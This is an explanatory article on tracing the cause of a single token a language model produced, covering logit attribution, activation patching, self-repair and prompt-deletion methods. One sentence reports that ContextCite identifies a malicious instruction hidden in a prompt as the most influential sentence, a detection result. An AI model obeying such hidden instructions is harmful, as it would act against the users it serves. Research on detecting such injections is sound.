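# Tracing the cause of a single token from a language model without rerunning it

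## How a token is produced, and what it means to trace its cause

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the network uses the text so far to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a separate step then picks one entry. Tracing the cause of a token means working out afterwards why that entry was picked over the others. The cause could be the words of the prompt, some part of the network, documents from its training, or chance. Running the network again on the same text and changing one thing at a time is the most direct way to find out. But the person asking may no longer have the model, may never have had it, or may doubt that a second run would match the first.

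How much we can learn about a token's cause without rerunning the model depends mainly on what someone saved when the model produced the token, but also on what "cause" means. Saved numbers can show how much a part of the network added to the token's score. They are much weaker evidence about whether the token would have changed without that part, and usually only a new run can determine that.

### From prompt to token

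Researchers in this field often use the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) use prompts of this form to test a tracing method in *Every Component is a Lookup*, partly because earlier researchers had already mapped a circuit behind the answer in GPT-2, a small model.

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, 13 of them if each word and the full stop gets its own. The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026),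 in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

stream after attention = stream + attention output

stream after MLP = stream after attention + MLP output

They leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block, a common simplification.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position, called the query, key and value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. At the final "to", for instance, a head can put most of its weight on "Alice" and copy information about that name into the last position. No position can draw on later ones, so only the last position has access to the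 whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neuron activations. More broadly, "activations" means all the intermediate numbers in a forward pass, which is one computation from input tokens to scores for the next token.

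After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at the last position with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. Each comparison is a dot product, and its result is that token's logit, or score. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out a consequence that much of the later work relies on. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

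logit of "Alice" = (token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · vector for "Alice"

The final normalisation complicates the split slightly because its scale depends on the whole vector, but the split still works if the scale is fixed at the value it had in that pass.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Alice", 3 for "Bob" and 2 for "the". Their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The software then either takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and starts the next forward pass.

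The draw matters even on a prompt with an obvious answer. Chen and colleagues ran 100 prompts of the Alice and Bob type through Pythia, a family of open research models. The version with 6.9 billion parameters gave the correct name an average probability of 0.466, so random draws would produce something else more than half the time.

### Four places to look

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides attribution research into three kinds, which trace an output to features of the input, components inside the model, or examples in the training data. All three apply to "Alice". The prompt names Alice once and Bob twice, certain heads carried the name to the last position, and training on some body of text set the weights that make those heads behave as they do.

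Text generation adds a fourth place where a cause can lie, in the random draw and the hardware's arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and different set-ups round them differently. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that switching between 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating-point numbers can move logits by up to about 0.5, enough to swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

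These four causes act jointly, so responsibility for the token doesn't divide into shares that add up to 100%. The training data acted only through the weights, the weights acted only on this prompt, and the draw acted only on the resulting probabilities. A full account of one token could name something in each place. The causes differ in how hard they are to check. Zhang, Han and their co-authors find that researchers use much the same techniques on inputs, components and data, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. But perturbing a word or a component takes one new forward pass, while removing a training example and observing the effect requires training a new model.

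### Contributions and difference-makers

A component's contribution is the amount its output added to a token's logit. Anyone with the component's output and the token's stored vector can compute it with one dot product. A difference-maker is something without which the model would have produced a different token. This second sense comes from philosophy, where David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). According to Mueller (2024), *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Lewis's test requires both that the effect would have occurred if the cause had occurred and that it would not have occurred if the cause had not.

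A component can be a cause in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the lead of "Alice" over "Bob", and the rest of the network subtracts 1. The lead is 3. Without either one of the heads it would still be 1, and greedy decoding would still produce "Alice", so neither head was necessary even though both contributed. Mueller calls this overdetermination, and argues that experiments built on Lewis's test will systematically miss such causes. Conversely, a component in an early layer may add nothing directly to the score of "Alice" but supply the signal a later head needs to find the name, so the answer could change without it. The random number used to sample the token is a more extreme case. It adds nothing to any logit, but a different number might have produced a different token.

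Following a chain of influence backwards also doesn't show which contributions are difference-makers. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of the duck. Each link is sound, but the boulder makes no difference to the hiker's survival, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Mueller expects this to be normal inside neural networks, where information can usually travel by many routes, except at bottlenecks that everything must pass through. The entire residual vector at the end of a layer may be one such bottleneck, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

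In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place such questions on a three-rung ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, or whether an activation tends to occur with an output. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing the activation changes the output across a set of prompts. The top rung is counterfactual, or whether changing the activation would have changed the output for this particular input. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to support claims on the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This is partly due to loose vocabulary, since the study scored verbs such as "encodes" by the causal meaning they can carry.

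"Why this token?" is a counterfactual question, which puts it on the top rung of the causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single token when the model's weights are available, because anyone with the weights can compute the forward pass with the intervention applied. In their own worked example, they accept a conclusion of the form "for this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal". The harder problem is deciding what counts as removing a component. A researcher can replace an attention head's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its value on another prompt. These are different counterfactuals and may give different answers.

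### The token that did not appear

The question "Why 'Alice'?" also leaves the alternative unstated. If it means "why Alice and not Bob?", the answer involves who already holds the drink. If it means "why a name and not 'the'?", the answer involves how English sentences tend to continue. Philosophers and psychologists call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an example: "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was not drinking, but a poor one if the alternative was tea. The foil is often left unstated, and *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that the reader may then have a different foil in mind from the one the explanation addresses.

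In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) explain why a model produced one token rather than a specific alternative, called the foil. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continued with "barking". A standard method with no foil tends to give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". "Dog" stood out when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when it was "walking". They also tested their methods on pairs of sentences where a known word determines the correct grammatical form, such as "teenagers" before "themselves". Overall, explanations with a foil identified the known word better than explanations without one, which did not always beat random scores.

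The mathematics points the same way. Add 10 to every logit and the softmax returns exactly the same probabilities, so a logit has no meaning on its own. The logit difference, which is the logit of the produced token minus that of the foil, does have one:

probability of "Alice" ÷ probability of "Bob" = *e* to the power of (logit of "Alice" − logit of "Bob")

A logit difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The difference is also a sum of contributions, and any contribution that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

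Finding a suitable foil in ordinary text is harder than these examples suggest. Tan and colleagues studied failures of small models on four public benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and an alternative that corrected the answer when substituted. They also required a logit difference above 1, partly to guard against rounding effects. They found such pairs for 41% of failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% in instruction following, coding and multi-step agent tasks. Looser criteria would have admitted more cases.

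### What counts as a rerun

A rerun is a new forward pass on the same input, made after the token was produced, with or without changes inside the model. Arithmetic on saved numbers is not a rerun, and neither is a backward pass, which computes gradients from an output back through the model, as long as it uses activations saved from the original forward pass. A pass on an edited prompt has a different input, but in practice it also requires a working copy of the model, so it belongs with reruns when the issue is access to the model.

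The evidence available for a given token then falls into six levels.

| What is available | What it allows | New forward pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Reading the prompt and output; searching training documents for similar passages, if those are open | No |
| Text with logged probabilities and random seed | Checking how close the foil came, and what role the draw played | No |
| Saved activations | Splitting a logit difference into contributions; checking which positions each head drew on | No |
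| Saved activations with a backward pass | Estimating how the logit difference responds to small changes | No |
| New forward passes | Changing a word, a head or a neuron and observing the output | Yes |
| Retraining | Leaving out training examples and observing the output of the new model | Yes |

Saved activations are of little use without at least some of the model's weights, and a backward pass needs nearly all of them. Each level also doesn't always include everything in the levels below it. New forward passes can regenerate unsaved activations, at least approximately, but can't recover a lost random seed.

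Researchers often advertise that their methods need only "a single forward pass". The phrase describes how much computation a method needs, and it can mislead someone who wants to avoid a rerun. For example, the method of Chen and colleagues uses one forward pass, without interventions or gradients, to divide the credit for a prediction among input tokens and internal paths. But the researchers ran that pass themselves for the analysis. If a deployed model produced a token last month and nobody saved the activations, that forward pass would be a rerun. If somebody did save them, a method of this kind can work from the record. It then yields contributions, which Chen and colleagues say show what the model did compute, not what it would compute under perturbation.

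A partial rerun is a middle option. While a model generates text, the serving software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache, so it only has to compute one position for each new token. Anyone who still has that cache can feed in the last input token again and recompute all the activations at that position alone. On a long prompt, this takes far less computation than a full rerun, and it recovers the vectors from which the logits were computed. However, it is still new computation after the fact, and it does not recover the residual streams at earlier positions.

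A record strictly needs to contain very little. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in standard transformers, the residual vectors of all positions at any one layer completely determine the next-token probabilities. Keys and values add no information, because each is a fixed function of the residual vector that enters its layer. In six models of up to 4 billion parameters, greedy decoding gave the same 30 tokens with and without the key-value cache. Keys and values rebuilt from saved residual vectors matched the originals bit for bit, except for the keys in layers with sliding-window attention. Those layers cover only a stretch of recent text and number positions differently.

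This result is of limited help in tracing a token without a rerun. "Any one layer" includes the start, where the residual vectors are just the token embeddings, so in that sense the text and the weights already contain all the information. But recovering the later layers from them means computing those layers again, which is a rerun. A fuller record saves this work and, more importantly, holds the numbers that actually occurred, which a second computation may not reproduce exactly because of rounding.

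### What a record would cost

Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores numbers in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One residual vector per layer comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would take up about 13 GB. The text of the same conversation, at 4 bytes per token, fits in 40 kilobytes.

The key-value cache is smaller, because in many models several query heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 key-value heads of size 128, the formula that Qasim and colleagues use gives

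2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB per token and 3.3 GB for the conversation. The first 2 stands for keys plus values. At each layer the cache holds 2,048 numbers per token where the residual stream has 8,192, so one can compute the cache from the residual vectors but not, in general, the residual vectors from the cache.

Someone interested in a single token could store much less data. The residual vectors at just the last position take 1.3 MB, and the difference between one layer's vector and the next is what that layer added. These differences show which layers favoured "Alice" over "Bob", but not which head did so or which earlier word the head drew on. Finding that out also requires the vectors at the other positions, or the separate output of each head. A backward pass needs still more data because it uses values from inside every attention and MLP block, which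 must be either stored beforehand or recomputed layer by layer from the saved vectors.

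## What running the model again establishes

To find out whether the model would have written "Alice" without a particular attention head, a researcher has to change the head's output, run the model again and compare the results. Researchers treat this kind of experiment, called an intervention, as the standard for judging methods that need less computation. For example, in *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) test methods that rank the sentences in a prompt by influence. They delete the highest-ranked sentences and measure how far the probability of the original response falls.

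Neural networks are unusually well suited to experiments that change one part of a system and run it again. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that researchers know every parameter, can read every internal value and can intervene as often as they like, although the parameters have no obvious meaning. But when researchers change one part, the rest of the network may respond in ways that hide what that part did in the original run.

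### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on another prompt. Suppose we want to know which parts of a model made it write "Alice" after "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt (the clean run) and record the logit difference between "Alice" and "Bob".
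2. Run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a drink to", and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one head's output at the last position, with the value from step 2. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat step 3 for other activations.

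The effect of the patch is then

effect = logit difference in the clean run − logit difference in the patched run

Researchers often divide the drop in the logit difference by the clean logit difference. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, does this. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, the effect is 2, or 0.67 after dividing. A value of 1 means the patch removed the preference completely, and the model switches to the other name only when the value passes 1.

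The contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts above are English sentences about two people at a store, so patching won't identify the parts of the model that handle English or stores. Heimersheim and Nanda list several kinds of contrast for sentences of this type. Applied to Alice and Bob, they look like this:

| Contrasting prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
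| "Alice and Bob … Alice gave" | Where the model represents the identity and position of the correct name |
| "Bob and Alice … Alice gave" | Where it represents the identity of the correct name, whose position stays the same |
| "Alice and Bob … Carol gave" | Parts that respond to the repetition of a name |
| "Carol and Dan … Erin gave" | All the parts involved in choosing the name |

### Necessary or sufficient

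The procedure above replaces an activation in the original run with a value from outside that run and checks whether the model still answers "Alice". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising inserts an activation from the original run into a run on the contrasting prompt and checks whether "Alice" comes back. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer.

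These tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any one of them prevents the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing, whereas the neuron's restored value already includes the effects of everything before it.

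The pattern reverses when two parts can each produce the answer alone. Noising either one has no effect because the other still produces the answer, while denoising either one restores it.

Noising seems the closer match for a question about one token that a model has already produced, because it starts from the run that produced the token and tests what would have broken it. But it can miss parts of the model that had a substitute, and the next two experiments show that substitutes are common.

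### The circuit behind "Alice"

The best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The study used 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

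Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to find the responsible heads, using what they call path patching. In ordinary patching, a change spreads through every later part of the network, so a head that raises the score of "Alice" directly looks the same as one that passes information to another head. Path patching changes only what one head delivers to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads at their original values. For the contrasting prompts, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

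Three heads in the late layers had a strong positive effect on the logit difference. On average, 59% of their attention went to the correct name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then traced which earlier heads direct this attention and continued back towards the input, which gave them a circuit of 26 heads.

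| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the correct name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name (the "subject") |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
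| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Give the induction heads information about the preceding token |

Interventions also showed what kind of information the heads exchange. The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name occurred twice and where it first occurred. By patching in outputs from specially built sentences, Wang and colleagues reversed either signal separately. The results roughly fit

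logit difference = 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

They then tested whether the circuit could do the task alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, their measure of faithfulness. However, a circuit with half as many heads came even closer to the full model, so a high score doesn't single out one explanation. A stricter test compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. A targeted search found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so although the circuit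 can produce the right answer, it leaves out much of what the full model can use.

The circuit helped predict errors. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name too should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Alice had a good day" before the last one, and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned the other name instead, the share was 0.4%.

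All these figures are averages over many sentences, so someone explaining "Alice" on one prompt can use the circuit to decide which heads to test, but has to repeat the interventions on that prompt. The circuit can also be used to check methods that don't intervene. Chen and colleagues compared their single-pass method with it and reported that the method recovered all three known connections between groups of heads.

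### When the rest of the network compensates

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before, listed in the table as backup name movers, now copied the correct name. The negative name movers also lowered that name's score by less, and one began to raise it. The name movers were the main heads writing the answer in the original run, but someone who saw only this experiment would conclude that they hardly mattered.

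This is self-repair, and it occurs well beyond one small model. McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 different replacements each time. They then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect:

direct effect = change in the token's logit with all other layers held at their original outputs

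total effect = change in the token's logit when later layers can respond

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removing it also takes away information that later layers use. In the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading token's score and subtracted less when that score was lower. This second effect can be mistaken for a backup. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head.

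Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

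Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit, and replacing its output brings that contribution to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Experiments have found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. Even if we knew that the network makes up for 60% of a head's contribution on average, we therefore couldn't use that figure to recover what the head did for one particular token.

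Some of the repair is a side effect of the arithmetic. The final normalisation step divides the residual vector by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the same step then enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing else after it, the formula is

change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in the head's contribution

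where *r* is the original size divided by the new size. Take an original logit of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and an *r* of 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present this as a rough indication.

McGrath and colleagues ask which is responsible for the output, the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the parts that compensate for it. It helps to distinguish contributions from difference-makers. The name movers contributed to "Alice" in the original run, but the model would probably have written it without them.

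### What replaces the original value

Zeros are the simplest replacement for a head's output, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later parts may depend on the head's typical output. An average over many texts keeps that typical output while removing what varies between texts. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice.

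A value from another prompt has the advantage of being one the head actually produces on some input. Causal tracing, an early form of patching, often uses random noise instead. As Kendiukhov (2025) recounts in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, researchers ran a model on a factual prompt, ran it again on a corrupted version, and restored states from the first run at each layer and position to see which ones recovered the fact. The results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. The original version corrupted the prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses a noise level of three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a level only slightly below the original one can let the model recover the right answer despite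 the corruption. Substituting another real name avoids this problem and supplies a natural foil.

How a component is removed can change the conclusion. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing the output of one last-layer head with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's score on text where the head had been helping. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness scores, including that of the 26-head circuit, are highly sensitive to how the experimenter removes the other parts. The 87% figure therefore depends on the particular test used as well as on the circuit.

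A successful patch can also mislead. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation to try to isolate a single concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a direction can combine a part that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output with an unrelated part that could affect the output but doesn't distinguish the prompts. Patching this direction changes the answer as expected, even though the model wasn't using it. A claim about one token is safer if it holds for several replacement values and for whole components as well as single directions.

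### Deleting parts of the prompt

Interventions on text avoid some of these problems, because a prompt with a sentence missing is still a fairly normal input. They also work without access to the model's internals, if the operator reports the probability of a given response. The simplest version deletes each sentence in turn and measures how far the probability of the original response falls, which takes one forward pass per sentence.

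ContextCite reduces the number of passes. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a simple model:

log-odds of the response ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the sentences kept

Each weight estimates how much its sentence supported the response. The fitting method assumes that only a few sentences matter, so it sets most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 passes were enough to identify the two that mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. Even with 32 passes, it matched or beat methods that use attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. It also ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the prompt as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

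These weights identify what led to a response, which may differ from what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, the sentence has a high weight even though it contradicts the statement.

The same method can target a single token by holding the response before that token fixed, but it can then miss causes that act through the earlier words. Suppose a sentence in the prompt caused the model to write "the patient is allergic", and these words led to the next token. Deleting the sentence while keeping those words may have little effect on that token, even though the sentence indirectly caused it.

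Long conversations are a harder test for ContextCite. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it to conversations between users and AI agents, with 64 passes for each result. In one dataset the median conversation has 77 sentences, so there are fewer measurements than unknown weights. That was also true in the Antarctica example, but the method still worked because only a few sentences mattered. It is less dependable when an action depends on many small pieces of a conversation.

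Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to predict the results of deletions. Their method, AT2, learns how informative each attention head is and then scores a sentence or word as

score = sum over all heads of (the head's coefficient × its attention to the source)

Learning AT2's coefficients takes 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes, but this happens only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as one forward pass. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate model to many deletions for every response. Averaging attention over all heads did poorly for one of the models.

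AT2 can approximate the result of an intervention without a new run on the text in question, if someone saved the attention weights or the hidden states from which to compute them. But it bases its estimate on how the model behaved on other texts, so the estimate could be wrong for an unusual prompt. The researchers also trained and tested it on whole sentences of output, so its accuracy for single output tokens is less certain.

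### Resampling from a point in the text

In a long answer, the main cause of a token is often something the model wrote earlier. For example, once the model has written "The current year is 2021", it will probably name the wrong British head of state. Researchers find such turning points by letting the model continue many times from different places in its output and seeing where the final answers change.

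Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for single tokens. At each position in a response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they generated a batch of continuations from the token the model had written and from each likely alternative, and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical model to find positions where the mix of answers shifted abruptly. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of the shifts in their seven tasks occurred at unexpected places, such as punctuation marks and the choice between "that" and "who".

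Models that reason at length before answering produce too much text to test every token this way. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore worked with sentences. They studied 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems by a model with 14 billion parameters, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. Among the continuations from before it, they kept those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They define the importance of a sentence as

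importance = divergence between final answers with a different sentence and final answers with the original one

where divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were most important. When the researchers used a simpler test, interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately, calculations appeared most important instead. The results probably differ because a plan often determines which calculations follow. A calculation may be necessary for the answer even though the model would almost always have performed that calculation after choosing the plan.

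Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with methods that take less computation. The amount of attention a sentence received from certain heads had a correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences. When they instead blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in later tokens, the correlation was 0.20. They consider these correlations substantial, given the noise and that the methods measure partly different things, but neither is strong enough to replace resampling for judging a particular sentence. They also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On easier or harder problems, fewer sentences could change the outcome.

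Resampling measures how a piece of text changes the probabilities of what follows. If a sentence raises the chance of a wrong answer from 30% to 80%, it is a plausible cause of the wrong answer, but the model might have made the same mistake without it.

### How many forward passes each method needs

The table assumes that the researcher already has the original output and its logits.

| Method | New forward passes | What the result is about |
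|---|---|---|
| Patching one component | 2, then 1 for each further component | The effect of a different value in that component |
| Path patching | 4, then 2 for each further path | The effect of one component through a chosen receiver |
| Deleting sentences one at a time | 1 per sentence | The effect of each sentence in the prompt |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | An estimate of those effects |
| AT2 | None if hidden states or attention weights are available, after about 64,000 for training | A forecast of those effects |
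| Resampling, as in *Thought Anchors* | 100 continuations per sentence, with 1 pass per new token | The effect of a passage on everything after it |

Patching every head in GPT-2 small at the last position takes 145 passes, one for the contrasting prompt and one for each of the 144 heads. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads would need 5,121. Gradient-based approximations can reduce this to a handful, with some loss of accuracy. Resampling takes far more computation. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence for a solution of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens produces 14,400 continuations. If each ran for half the original length, the model would have to generate about 30 million tokens.

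Saved activations can shorten some of these runs, as in the partial rerun described earlier. For a patch at the last position, the model recomputes only the later layers at that position. A patch or deletion earlier in the prompt changes every position after it, so most of the saved values no longer apply.

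## Splitting one saved forward pass into contributions

Saved activations can shorten a rerun, and they also let you calculate how much each part of the model added to a token's score. This split is exact for the last step of the computation. Tracing further back, to the words and attention heads that influenced those parts, requires extra rules for dividing credit, and different rules can give different answers from the same activations.

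### Direct logit attribution

The simplest way to split the score is called direct logit attribution. It relies on the final residual vector being a sum of component outputs. To explain "Alice" rather than "Bob", we subtract Bob's stored vocabulary vector from Alice's and compare the result with each piece:

contribution of a component = (component output ÷ scale) · (vector for "Alice" − vector for "Bob")

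With the normalisation scale fixed at its original value, the terms add up exactly to the logit difference. In many models the normalisation also subtracts the average of the vector's entries, multiplies by learned weights and adds learned constants. The subtraction and multiplication apply to each piece separately, and the constants add one small term that is the same for every prompt.

With made-up numbers, the result for one prompt could look like this:

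| Part of the model | Contribution to "Alice" over "Bob" |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.1 |
| First name-mover head | 2.0 |
| Second name-mover head | 1.5 |
| Negative name-mover head | −0.8 |
| Everything else | 0.3 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.1** |

A logit difference of 3.1 means odds of about 22 to 1 in favor of the answer. The first name mover contributed most of that difference, and one head reduced it.

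Each head's term can be split again by position, because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. For instance, 1.9 of the first head's 2.0 might come from the position of "Alice". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these smaller terms over each of two parts of a prompt to compare their direct contributions to the first token of the response. However, by a late layer the vector at a position also contains information from earlier words, so the term for a position doesn't reflect only the word there.

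These splits require little data. In the earlier 80-layer example, 1.3 MB was enough for a split by layer. A split by head also needs each head's result before the layer combines them. With 64 heads of size 128, this adds 8,192 numbers per layer, or 1.3 MB across all 80 layers.

### What the sum leaves out

Without the first name mover, the logit difference would be the 1.1 suggested by the table only if nothing else changed. The experiments on self-repair show that the normalisation scale and the contributions of other parts often do change.

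The sum also doesn't credit a component for effects that pass through later components, such as those of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "Bob". *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into readable programs, describes a related mistake. Suppose an MLP affects the answer only through a later head that transforms its output. Comparing the MLP's output directly with the vocabulary vectors skips that transformation, so the tokens it appears to favour may be unrelated to its actual role.

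A third problem arises when later layers erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied this in a model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output was still in the residual stream:

fraction remaining = (residual vector · head output) ÷ (head output · head output)

For one head in the first layer, the fraction stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote roughly the opposite of the first-layer head's output. When the researchers removed that output from what the six heads read, the fraction stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to that output.

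Direct logit attribution credits the first head and the six erasing heads separately, even though the erasing heads offset, on average, about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. The researchers built four prompts on which the method gives misleading results. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed the head 300 unrelated texts, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it wasn't responding to the cupboard. This was one head in one small model, and it is unclear how common such cases are in large models.

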